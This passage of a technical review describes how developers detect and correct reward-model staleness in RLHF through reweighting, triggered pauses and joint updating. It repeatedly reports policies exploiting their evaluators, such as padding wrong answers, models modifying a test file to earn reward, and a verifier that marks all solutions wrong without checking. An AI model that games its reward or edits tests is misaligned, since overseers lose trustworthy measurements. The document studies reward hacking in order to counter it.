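When new labels are too expensive, a developer can try to get more from the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues begin with the reason why an evaluator fitted to the starting policy, $\pi_1$, is wrong for a later policy, $\pi_i$. Let $L_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the evaluator's usual training loss, averaged over labelled comparisons in which the policy $\pi$ produced both outputs. As the number of labels on $\pi_1$'s outputs grows, training approaches the parameters $\phi^\circ$ that minimize $L_{\pi_1}$. The later policy needs the parameters $\phi^*$ that minimize $L_{\pi_i}$.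 By the definition of a minimum,

$$L_{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

and the two sides are generally equal only while the policy hasn't moved. More labels bring the evaluator closer to $\phi^\circ$, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent.

The argument assumes that the evaluator can't represent the annotators' preferences exactly. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the evaluator's score can only be a linear function of length. The best-fitting line slopes upwards for a starting policy that writes 50 to 250 words, but downwards for a later policy that writes 400 to 600 words. Collecting more labels can't produce a single line that suits both policies.

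Importance weighting changes the target. It multiplies each old comparison's loss by the ratio of its probability under the later policy to its probability under the starting one. The prompts and the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so they cancel:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The weighted average loss over $\pi_1$'s comparisons equals $L_{\pi_i}$, so training now approaches $\phi^*$ without any new outputs or labels.

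The invented example of padded answers from the start of this report shows both the benefit and the drawback of reweighting old comparisons. The starting policy gave 50% correct, 49% plainly wrong and 1% padded wrong answers, and the late policy gave 30%, 5% and 65%. A comparison between a correct and a padded answer gets a weight of $(0.30/0.50) \times (0.65/0.01) = 39$, and one between a correct and a plainly wrong answer gets about 0.06. Among 1,000 old comparisons, about ten are of the first kind, with a total weight of 390, and 490 are of the second, with a total weight of 30. The evaluator's training now emphasizes the outputs that matter, but it depends heavily on ten labels. If the starting policy had never padded an answer, there would be no comparisons of the first kind to reweight.

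Ackermann and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by raising the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their language-model experiments. In the example, 39 becomes 1.004 and 0.06 becomes 0.997. Real weights can be far more extreme, because they multiply the probabilities of many tokens, but the correction is still small. A comparison that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely keeps about 90% of its weight.

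Retraining the evaluator after every policy update would take too many resources, so the method retrains it after every 100,000 samples. Training then continues from the latest policy. The method also resets the critic and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the supervised model, since the new evaluator should be most accurate near that policy.

In their main test, models with about a billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, and a gold model with 8 billion parameters compared the results with reference summaries. The table gives the win rates from one seed:

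| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with the original reward model | 59.7% |
| The same, with the critic and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| The same as plain PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models in succession | 68.6% |
| Full method, three | 71.7% |
| Full method, four | 74.4% |
| Full method, five | 74.9% |

Better evaluators account for only part of the gain from 59.7% to 74.9%. The runs with four and five reward models also trained the policy for longer than plain PPO did. With three reward models, the amount of training was the same as for plain PPO, and the gain was 12 points. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced nearly 8 of those points, so in this comparison retraining accounts for at most the remaining 4. No control retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the effect of the weighting wasn't isolated.

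The method as a whole has better support. Over three seeds, the win rate averaged 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% with three reward models. The method also beat ordinary training on larger models, by 28 points at 2.8 billion parameters and 15 points at 6.9 billion, with one seed each. The gains were only about 3 points on a set of short chatbot tasks. Adjusting the strength of the KL penalty improved PPO but didn't close the gap on the summarization task.

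Two refreshes added about 19% to the running time, from 549 to 653 minutes. Each refresh took 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 to train the reward model, compared with 169 minutes for each stage of policy training. The method requires the starting policy's probability for every labelled output, so it can't use comparisons from unknown models.

Refreshing more often lowered the final gold score in a comparison with one seed per setting. An interval of 100,000 samples scored higher than 50,000 or 25,000, and 10,000 scored much lower. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the critic was the cause, because its error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset. With an interval of 10,000, the policy would always be training with a critic that was still inaccurate. A critic warm-up after each refresh might allow shorter intervals, but they didn't test one.

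This is consistent with the finding by Asghari and colleagues that frequent updates help, because their policy update uses no critic and every refresh in their experiments brought new labels. An interval that works for one training algorithm may therefore be too short for another, even if the evaluator becomes stale at the same rate.

In the two studies that compared ways of continuing the policy, continuing from the latest policy worked for Ackermann and colleagues but failed for Wolf and colleagues. A likely reason is that Wolf's policies, trained with a KL penalty 500 times weaker than Ackermann's, had overoptimized badly before the first refresh, while Ackermann's had only stopped improving. Continuing from the latest policy looks reasonable if it still beats its starting point on gold labels when the refresh is due. If it doesn't, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint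 or to the supervised model.

### Learning from unlabelled outputs

Reweighting does not use the current policy's outputs. Two other methods train the evaluator on those outputs without human labels.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) refreshes the reward model once, after a full run of policy training, and then restarts the policy from the supervised model. The better of its two versions creates new comparisons by sampling ten outputs per prompt and grouping those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the outputs, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred output and a random output from another group becomes the rejected one. The other version instead trains the reward model to represent two outputs for the same prompt similarly.

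The invented comparisons slightly raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against a reference model, from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated annotators and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones. The invented labels matched the simulated annotator's only 59% of the time. The outputs they marked as preferred were also longer, averaging 510 characters against 449 for the rejected ones. When Ackermann and colleagues implemented the method, it did worse than plain PPO in three of four settings, though they worked from the paper's description because they found no public code.

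The method assumes that the policy's most common answer is usually the best one. Once the policy has learned an exploit, however, the exploit may be its most common answer, and the refresh would then make the evaluator's error worse.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, avoid guessing which output is better. Their method, DIAL, adapts the reward model after every epoch of PPO:

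1. Sample unlabelled outputs from the current policy.
2. Train a small extra network to tell the reward model's internal representations of these outputs from those of the old, labelled ones.
3. Adjust the reward model so that the extra network can no longer tell them apart, while still training it to rank the labelled pairs correctly.

The hope is that features that separate good old outputs from bad ones will also separate good new outputs from bad ones. Wu and Choudhury tested this on potentially harmful prompts, where the policy had to comply or refuse. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a frozen reward model.

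Matching the representations of old and new outputs doesn't guarantee that the reward model matches the right outputs with each other. Wu and Choudhury warn that the model can learn a shortcut that makes old and new outputs look alike without carrying over what people preferred. For instance, if a policy has begun to pad its wrong answers, the reward model could represent them like the old correct ones. The unlabelled outputs wouldn't reveal this mistake, so a developer who refreshes this way still needs gold labels on the current policy's outputs to check the result.

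## Pausing the policy when a measurement fails

A fixed refresh interval that suits one run may not suit another. In Wang's four runs with the same policy and judge, for example, exploitation began at very different times. If the developer instead pauses the run and repairs the evaluator only after a measurement fails, they avoid unnecessary refreshes. But the measurements require labels, and if they are noisy, the developer can pause a healthy run or miss a failing one.

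### A precedent in model-based reinforcement learning

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) used an early gate of this kind in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO). They trained policies for simulated robots inside learned models of the environment, which predict how a robot will move. This needs little data from the real environment, but the policy can learn movements that work only because a model is wrong.

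ME-TRPO therefore trains $K$ models. After every five policy updates, it computes the share of them that predict an improvement:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\eta_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat\eta_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $\hat\eta_k(\pi)$ is the total reward that model $k$ predicts for policy $\pi$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Policy training continues while the share of models that predict an improvement is above 70%, which means at least four out of five. When the share drops below that, the method allows a few more updates in case it recovers. If it doesn't, the method stops training the policy, collects new data from the real environment, refits the models and starts again.

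The check uses no real data, so it misses any error that all the models share. But each pause brings in real data, which the robot's environment supplies automatically. For a language model, the equivalent is a batch of gold labels that somebody has to pay for.

### Halting on expert grades

Ye and Benton tested a triggered pause on two writing tasks. In one, the language model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. The expert wrote a critique of each output and scored it from 0 to 100. The evaluator was the same model as the starting policy, prompted to grade.

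In this procedure, a refresh changes the evaluator's prompt and leaves its parameters alone. These are the steps for the stories:

1. Sample new stories from the current policy and have the expert grade them.
2. Have the expert model turn ten graded stories into a rubric, which tells the evaluator what to look for and how to score it. Produce 20 rubrics in this way.
3. Measure each rubric's advantage correlation with the expert on 800 graded stories, and combine the best three into the new evaluator.
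4. Train the policy for 50 steps, averaging several gradings of each story to reduce noise.
5. Have the expert grade 100 stories from the updated policy.
6. If the expert's score has fallen by less than a standard deviation since the last checkpoint, return to step 4. Otherwise return to step 1.

The procedure used 960 graded plans to choose among ten rubrics for the experiment plans. Grades from step 5 go into a shared pool, so later rounds can reuse them.

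Anyone copying step 6 has to decide which standard deviation to use. Suppose the scores of individual stories have a standard deviation of 10 points. The mean of 100 stories then has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 1.4 points. With a threshold of 10 points, noise will almost never trigger a pause, but the policy can lose 9 points without triggering one. With a threshold of 1 point, a policy that hasn't changed at all will fail 24% of its checks.

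Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a steady decline, because each drop may be smaller than the threshold. Comparing with the best checkpoint so far prevents this, but the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so this comparison needs a slightly wider threshold.

### What the pauses achieved

Ye and Benton report results as the share of the performance gap recovered:

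$$\text{PGR} = \frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

$J$ is the expert's average score, and $J_{\text{expert}}$ is that average for a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. This direct training raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points on stories and 6 on plans. The label savings in the table are also relative to direct training.

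| Method | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading prompt, run ended when the expert's score falls | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, updated at triggered pauses | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer labels | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned evaluator, fixed intervals, fewer labels | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned evaluator, fixed intervals, more labels | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

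The method in the top row is a useful control for the one in the second. It also used expert checks, every 50 to 100 steps, but it ended the run when the score fell instead of pausing to rewrite the rubric. On the plans, this simpler rule did at least as well.

On the stories, the rubrics did much better than the original prompt, but the pauses account for little of the improvement. The expert's score rose in the first iteration, and later rubric updates did not raise it substantially further. A better starting prompt probably explains most of the difference.

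The repairs failed because new rubrics couldn't restore the evaluator's accuracy. After 350 steps of training, rubrics rewritten for the current policy generally had a lower advantage correlation than the original rubrics had at step 0. In later iterations, the evaluator also gave nearly its maximum score even after the update. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has optimized against an evaluator, changing the prompt has less and less effect on the evaluator's judgment. A rule that resumed training at any positive correlation would sometimes have let the expert's score keep falling.

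Monitoring and the search over prompts used most of the labels. The story run needed about 3,000 expert grades, but each rubric drew on only ten graded stories. A variant without monitoring or the search over prompts gave the evaluator expert-graded examples for each writing prompt. It also recovered about 35% of the gap on stories, with about 5,000 grades, but did not improve results on plans.

### The same task at fixed intervals

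Ye and Benton's other procedure fine-tunes the evaluator to reproduce the expert's full critique and score. It updates the evaluator at fixed intervals because the fine-tuned evaluators resisted exploitation better and reasonable changes to the interval made little difference. For stories, the largest version began with 20,000 grades and added 10,000 every 800 steps, while the smallest began with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 500 steps.

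These runs did far better than the gated ones, but they don't show that a timer works better than a gate. They changed the evaluator's parameters, while the gated runs changed only its prompt, and they used more grades. The gated run used 3,000 grades, fifty times fewer than direct training, which implies about 150,000 for direct training. Using twenty times fewer than that means about 7,500, or two and a half times as many as the gated run. Ye and Benton also trained only one or two runs per method.

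One comparison shows that a gate would be more useful when the evaluator is quickly overoptimized. An evaluator trained on as much data as the largest version, but only to predict the expert's score, became overoptimized within 200 steps of every update, although each update brought it back into agreement with the expert on the current policy's outputs. If it were updated only every several hundred steps, the policy would get worse for most of the time between updates. Training on the full critiques made the evaluator much more robust.

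Refreshing seems to have helped the fine-tuned evaluators. When Ye and Benton trained new policies from scratch, the evaluators from the second and third iterations recovered the full gap on stories, but the first, trained only on the starting policy's outputs, did not. The later evaluators had also learned from more labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer outputs.

### Other measurements and responses

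Other gates differ in what they measure and how much they interrupt training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* requires each round of training to improve the policy by a minimum amount. EvalStop (Zhang and colleagues) automatically stops training after repeated declines. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) gives a critic extra training when its accuracy drops. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward without pausing the policy's training.

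| Source | Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* | Win rate against the previous policy, according to the current reward model | Best checkpoint below 60% | End the iteration and keep the previous policy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on a separate evaluation | Two declines in a row | End the run and keep the best checkpoint |
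| Han and colleagues | Critic's AUC on 256 recent examples | Below 0.9 | Eight extra critic updates |
| Umer and colleagues | Change in how the policy's outputs differ from each other | Drift above 0.2 | Reweight the reward and strengthen the KL penalty |

The 60% rule has a serious flaw as a guard against exploitation. The developers save a checkpoint every 50 steps and compare its outputs with the previous policy's on 2,000 prompts. That sample is large enough, with a standard error of about 1 point, but the reward model that picks the winners is the one the policy has just trained on. A policy that learns to exploit it will win more comparisons and pass the gate. The collapses in Wang's runs would have counted as excellent progress under this rule. The rule can detect a round in which the policy has stopped learning, but detecting exploitation would require a different judge.

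EvalStop avoids this problem by using a score that the policy doesn't train on. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising. With a check after every 15% of the run, the rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs, and 98.3% of the runs it ended were declining. A rule that ended every RLHF run at 65% of its planned length caught all the declining runs, but only 57% of the runs it ended were declining.

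EvalStop saved more compute when it checked more often: 24% of the planned computation with a check every 5% of the run, 10% at the default interval, and under 1% with a check every 30%. Requiring four declines in a row instead of two made the rule almost useless, because a run that peaks late has few checks left. Noise also made the rule less accurate. At the highest noise level tested, 81% of the runs it stopped were declining, and it failed to stop 30% of the declining runs.

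Those simulated healthy runs never level off, so they produce fewer false alarms than real runs would. If a run's true score is flat and each measurement has independent noise, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Over 20 checks, the chance of two declines in a row at some point is about 97%. Stopping a run on a plateau does little harm because the best checkpoint is kept. But using the same rule to decide when to refresh the evaluator would often waste labels on an evaluator that hadn't become worse.

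### A minimum accuracy for the critic

Han and colleagues train a language model that refines all the words of an answer together over many steps. Their critic predicts from a partly refined answer whether a program will accept the final version, and the policy changes its output in whatever direction raises that prediction. The critic's errors therefore directly affect how the policy changes, much as a learned evaluator's errors would, even though the program defines the reward.

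The critic normally gets two updates for every policy update. Every ten iterations, the method measures how well the critic separates successes from failures. If the AUC is below 0.9, the critic gets eight more updates before the next policy update. The critic trains on examples from about the last 512 iterations, but the check uses only the newest 256 examples, which come from the last eight iterations. This is a good design for a gate because the result reflects the critic's recent accuracy, without being skewed by older examples. However, the check covers only one stage of refinement, and the policy also trains on the critic's predictions at earlier stages.

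In an ablation on the number puzzle Game24, the policy finished at 57.5% accuracy when the critic was updated regularly. When the critic was frozen during policy training, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached 100%. This is strong evidence for updating the critic, but the ablation removed all critic updates, so it doesn't isolate the AUC check's contribution. Labels are also easy to get in Game24, because a program checks every answer.

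### Adjusting the reward without a halt

Umer and colleagues use a frozen evaluator that compares responses along three learned dimensions instead of giving each response a single score. The dimensions correspond only roughly to qualities such as factual accuracy or verbosity. Their controller measures how much the policy's responses to a prompt differ along each dimension. If $\alpha_l(t)$ is dimension $l$'s share of the total variance at step $t$, the drift is

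$$D(t) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l(t) \log \frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}$$

The reasoning is that a policy exploiting one dimension will produce responses that differ mainly along that dimension. If all three shares start at one third, one has to rise to about 64%, with the other two equal to each other, before the drift passes the threshold of 0.2.

The controller then lowers the weight of the dimensions whose share has grown and raises the weight of the others. It also multiplies the strength of the KL penalty by 1.5, up to 20 times its starting value. Once the drift is back under the threshold, both settings slowly return to normal. If the controller acts at every step, the penalty can reach its maximum in eight steps and takes about 300 to return.

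The on/off comparison used the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers with a reference model's. The figures are win rates, adjusted for length:

| Evaluator | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | on | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
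| 8 billion parameters | off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | on | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

By epoch 5, results are 9 to 11 percentage points higher with the controller than without it. Much of that gap disappears if the developer can stop each run at its best epoch. The best results are then 56.8% with the controller and 55.9% without it for the larger evaluator, and 51.1% and 48.6% for the smaller one. The controller's clearest benefit is that results depend less on when training stops.

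The reported drift also makes it unclear how the controller produced its gains. Without the controller, drift at the end of epoch 3 was 0.11 with the larger evaluator and 0.18 with the smaller one, both under the threshold of 0.2. Unless drift had peaked above 0.2 earlier, the controller would not have acted on runs like these, and variation between runs would have to explain the gap of nearly 4 points at epoch 3.

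A threshold that is too low can cancel the controller's benefit. With the larger evaluator and three epochs of training, the win rate was 52.4% with a threshold of 0.05, slightly below the 52.8% without a controller. It was 55.2% with a threshold of 0.1 and 55.6% with 0.4. Umer and colleagues attribute the loss at 0.05 to the controller undoing legitimate changes, since a policy that is improving may also concentrate on one dimension.

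### A gate over 1,000 steps

An invented run shows how a gate can go wrong and what a pause should involve. The policy trains for 1,000 steps, and every 50 steps annotators compare 100 new pairs of its outputs. The 20 checks cost 2,000 labels. The evaluator starts with a pairwise accuracy of 75%, and the developer follows these rules:

1. Pause the policy if the evaluator orders 64 or fewer of the 100 pairs correctly.
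2. Label 100 more pairs from the paused policy. If the evaluator gets at least 72 right, resume training without a refresh.
3. Otherwise, return the policy to the last checkpoint at which the evaluator got at least 72 right, and refresh the evaluator with labels on the paused policy's outputs.
4. Test the refreshed evaluator on 100 new pairs from the paused policy. Resume training from the restored checkpoint only if it gets at least 72 right.

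| Step | Evaluator's true accuracy | Correct out of 100 | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 75% | 77 | Continues |
| 300 | 75% | 63 | Pauses (false alarm) |
| 300, second sample | 75% | 76 | Resumes without a refresh |
| 500 | 74% | 73 | Continues |
| 550 | 70% | 70 | Continues |
| 600 | 65% | 67 | Continues |
| 650 | 61% | 66 | Continues |
| 700 | 58% | 57 | Pauses (late alarm) |
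| 700, second sample | 58% | 60 | Restores step 500 and refreshes the evaluator |
| 700, after the refresh | 74% | 75 | Resumes from step 500 |

The false alarm at step 300 requires 100 labels and no training. The probability of a false alarm is about 0.9% at any one check, but the chance of at least one in 20 checks is about 17%. Without the second sample, the developer would have refreshed the evaluator unnecessarily.

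The late alarm does more harm. The evaluator's accuracy had fallen to 65% by step 600, but a check on 100 pairs detects a drop that large only about 45% of the time, so the policy trained for another 100 steps on unreliable scores. Returning to step 500 discards 200 steps of computation, but it also removes exploits that might survive further training, as in the runs by Wolf and colleagues. Checks with more pairs would have raised the alarm sooner but cost more.

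Setting a higher threshold for resuming than for pausing makes the developer less likely to resume with a weak evaluator. If the evaluator needed only 65 of 100 pairs right to resume, one still at 65% accuracy would pass about 55% of the time. Requiring 72 cuts this to about 9%. A fully repaired evaluator, at 75% accuracy, would also fail the stricter test about one time in five, so the rules should allow another test before the developer abandons the run.

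The final test of the refreshed evaluator has to use the paused policy's outputs. The old evaluator was already accurate on outputs from the restored step-500 policy, so even an evaluator that had learned nothing from the refresh would probably pass a test on those. The policy could then find the same exploit again.

If the refresh takes 1,000 labels and no further alarms occur, the whole run uses 3,700 labels. The other 2,700 are used for the 20 planned checks, four repeated checks after the return to step 500, the two second samples and the final test. After each check, the developer can add its labels to the evaluator's training data, as Ye and Benton do, and collect new pairs for the next test.

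### Testing whether the timing matters

If a gated run beats one with a frozen evaluator, the evaluator refreshes alone may explain the result. To test whether timing the refreshes by the measurement helps, the developer needs a control run with the same number of refreshes and labels, but with the refreshes at times unrelated to the measurement.

This control can borrow its timing from another run. The developer trains several gated runs with different random seeds and records every pause, refresh and return to an earlier checkpoint. Each control run then follows the record of a gated run with a different seed. It labels its own current outputs at the recorded times and goes back by the same number of steps. If the gated runs end with a higher gold reward, the measurement helped. If the two groups do equally well, a timer would have been enough. The large differences between Wang's four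 runs suggest that borrowed times would often be wrong, so this test has a good chance of revealing any benefit.

The developer also needs to know whether the measurement is worth the labels it uses. In the invented run, a schedule without checks could use all 3,700 labels for three refreshes of more than 1,200 each. A gate that beats the borrowed timing could still do worse than this schedule, which would train the evaluator on many more labels.

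Both comparisons need repeated runs. The developer needs about 16 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs, at the usual 5% significance level. That takes a lot of compute for a large policy, but it would be feasible with small models like Wang's.

The published comparisons do not settle this question. Ye and Benton's two procedures differ in both how and when they update the evaluator. For Umer and colleagues' controller, a suitable control would apply the same changes to the reward weights and the KL penalty at times taken from another run. A simpler first test would use a constant but stronger KL penalty. The closest comparison is Zhang and colleagues' rule that ends every run at a fixed point regardless of its score, but it tests when to stop training rather than when to refresh an evaluator.

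## Updating the policy and the evaluator together

A developer who can't predict when the evaluator will become stale can update it after every policy update, or every few. This joint updating needs labels faster than human annotators can supply them. VARL, for example, samples 1,024 outputs per step, or more than 100,000 in 100 steps. Asghari and colleagues could update their evaluator after every batch because a larger model simulated the annotators' choices.

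The labels therefore have to come from a cheaper source, such as an answer key, a set of demonstrations or the models themselves. The source determines which of the evaluator's errors the updates can correct.

### Labels from an answer key

*Cooper* trains policies on mathematics problems with known answers. Its evaluator is a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution. A program could compare the final answer with the reference answer directly, but such programs reject many correct solutions because of their format. In a test on 1,098 solutions, the program accepted 345 of the 549 correct ones and 15 of the 549 wrong ones. This means 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but so were 28% of those it rejected. *Cooper* therefore takes its examples of correct solutions from those the program accepts, but doesn't use rejected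 solutions as examples of wrong ones.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample 16 solutions per question from the policy, and score them with the reward model.
2. Pick one solution at random from those the program accepts.
3. Have an assistant model rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the program accepts the rewrite, try again.
4. Update the policy with GRPO, using the scores from step 1.
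5. Update the reward model to score the original solution above the rewritten one. Skip any question without a valid pair.

With a frozen reward model, the training reward rose to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120. With joint updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table gives the reported MATH500 results for both policies:

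| Policy | Before training | Program as reward | Frozen reward model | Joint updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.6% | 57.6% | 29.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 29.6% | 34.2% | 20.7% | 34.9% |

Joint updating prevented the collapse, but it was barely better than using the program alone as the reward. A developer with a similar program and answer key would gain little by adding a learned evaluator. Also, no run trained the frozen reward model on the same number of extra pairs beforehand, so the results don't show that the timing of the updates mattered.

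*Cooper* cites the reward model's steady benchmark accuracy, about 89.7% throughout the run, as evidence that the updates didn't destabilize it. But the original reward model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and the policy exploited it when it was frozen. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a reward model is safe to train on.

The choice of training pairs also limits what the updates can correct. The negative examples are made by rewriting correct solutions, so the policy's own wrong solutions never enter the reward model's training. An update can make an exploit less rewarding only indirectly, by making the score depend more on the final answer. If the policy stops producing correct solutions, the updates stop too, because there is nothing to rewrite.

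*RL Tango* (2025) trains its evaluator on the policy's solutions, both right and wrong. The evaluator is a language model that writes a judgment of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It also learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its verdict matches the answer key, so nobody has to label individual steps. After a 40-step warm-up, the evaluator is updated once for every three policy updates because the policy learns more slowly.

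The policy's advantage combines the answer key with the verifier's judgments of the steps:

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{key}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}$$

With GRPO, the verifier's weight $\alpha$ decays exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001 to reduce the risk of reward hacking later in training. The verifier has the most influence early on, when the policy has had little time to learn to exploit the verifier's flaws.

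When an early policy gets most problems wrong, its verifier can earn a high reward by calling every solution wrong without checking. The verifier in *RL Tango* soon learned to do this. The paper's remedy is to weight each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions with the same label. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, and the correct ones' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 25%.

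After 200 policy steps, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO using only the answer key. An ablation tested whether the verifier had to keep learning, using the simpler task of joining the last letters of several words. With a frozen verifier, the policy didn't improve for the first 20 steps and finished below plain GRPO, but it finished above plain GRPO when the policy and verifier were updated together.

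That frozen verifier gave inaccurate feedback from the start, so the ablation mainly shows the harm an immature evaluator does. A fairer control would train the verifier on the starting policy's solutions, freeze it, and then train the policy. Another run in the ablation trained a verifier while the policy stayed fixed, but *RL Tango* doesn't report training a policy with that verifier. The ablation also measures accuracy, not exploitation, which the answer key would have limited anyway.

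PRIME, an earlier method, gives the policy a reward for each token. It computes these rewards with a process reward model, which evaluates the parts of an answer as well as the whole. A fixed process reward model becomes stale as the policy changes, and labels for individual steps are too expensive to refresh it often. PRIME avoids this expense by using a language model whose reward for token $y_t$ is

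$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the process reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards predicts whether the final answer is correct. Updating the evaluator on every new batch therefore requires only a check of the final answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that PRIME keeps only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers. It also notes that adding up process rewards over the rest of an answer amplifies their errors, and that a policy can exploit steps that receive too much reward.

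PRIME works less well where answers aren't simply right or wrong. *The Flip Side of RLHF* tested it on open-ended instructions, where it lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.0% to 43.4%. On mathematics, *RL Tango* reports an average of 44.8% for PRIME and 49.5% for its own method. Neither comparison includes PRIME with a frozen process reward model, so neither isolates the effect of updating that model online.

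### Labels from demonstrations

Examples of good outputs can also supply labels. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, a method for tasks where a program checks part of what matters and demonstrations show the rest. VARL trains a discriminator to estimate the probability $D$ that an output is a demonstration rather than something the policy produced. The policy's reward is $D$ if the output passes the program's check and zero otherwise.

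Their test of reward hacking used arithmetic puzzles with a deliberately flawed training reward. The policy had to combine several numbers to reach a target, and return a file with its solution and an unchanged copy of a test file. The training reward ran the solution against the returned test, so the policy could also earn it by changing the test. The gold reward used the original test. A stronger language model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations, and in 10% of them it cheated by changing the test.

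VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with a hacking rate of 1%. Damani and colleagues also fine-tuned policies on the same demonstrations and then trained them on the flawed test without a discriminator. Those policies' hacking rates stayed above 96%, whether training used no KL penalty or either of two penalty strengths. A cheating answer can reuse most of an honest answer's wording, so it may add little to the KL penalty, which is based on token probabilities.

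The discriminator's schedule has three parts:

- For the first 20 steps, only the discriminator trains.
- After that, the discriminator gets an update only if its accuracy on the latest batch is below 0.8.
- Half of the policy outputs it trains on are recent, and half are a random sample from the whole run. All of them have passed the program's check.

The accuracy rule works in the opposite direction from most gates in this report. It pauses the evaluator when the evaluator is too accurate, and the policy keeps training. The reason lies in how a perfect discriminator would score an output $z$:

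$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

where $\rho(z)$ is the output's probability among demonstrations and $\pi(z)$ its probability under the policy. If the discriminator can easily recognize everything the policy produces, $D$ is close to zero for every output. All the outputs for a prompt then earn almost the same reward. VARL doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so these tiny differences produce almost no policy update. Pausing the discriminator gives the policy time to catch up.

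This rule makes sense only because "accuracy" here means how well the discriminator recognizes the policy's outputs. Higher accuracy against gold labels would be no reason to pause training a reward model. Low accuracy is also ambiguous for a discriminator, since 50% could mean that the policy now matches the demonstrations perfectly or that the discriminator has learned nothing.

The same formula suggests how joint updating can suppress an exploit. Suppose 90% of the policy's passing outputs and 10% of the demonstrations cheat, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. A perfect discriminator would give a cheating output $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest one 0.9. In the actual run, hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator began to classify cheating outputs as the policy's once they became common.

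By this calculation, though, the pressure would disappear once the policy's cheating rate fell to 10%, because both kinds of output would then score 0.5. The measured rate of 1% is well below that, so a perfect discriminator doesn't fully explain it. The calculation also implies that the discriminator would reward cheating if most of the demonstrations contained it.

The old samples in the discriminator's training data keep it from forgetting earlier exploits. Without them, the policy could stop using an exploit until the discriminator no longer recognized it, then start using it again. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same principle in a method that learns rewards from demonstrations alone. It treats training as a game in which each reward update has to separate the demonstrations from the outputs of all past policies, not just the latest one.

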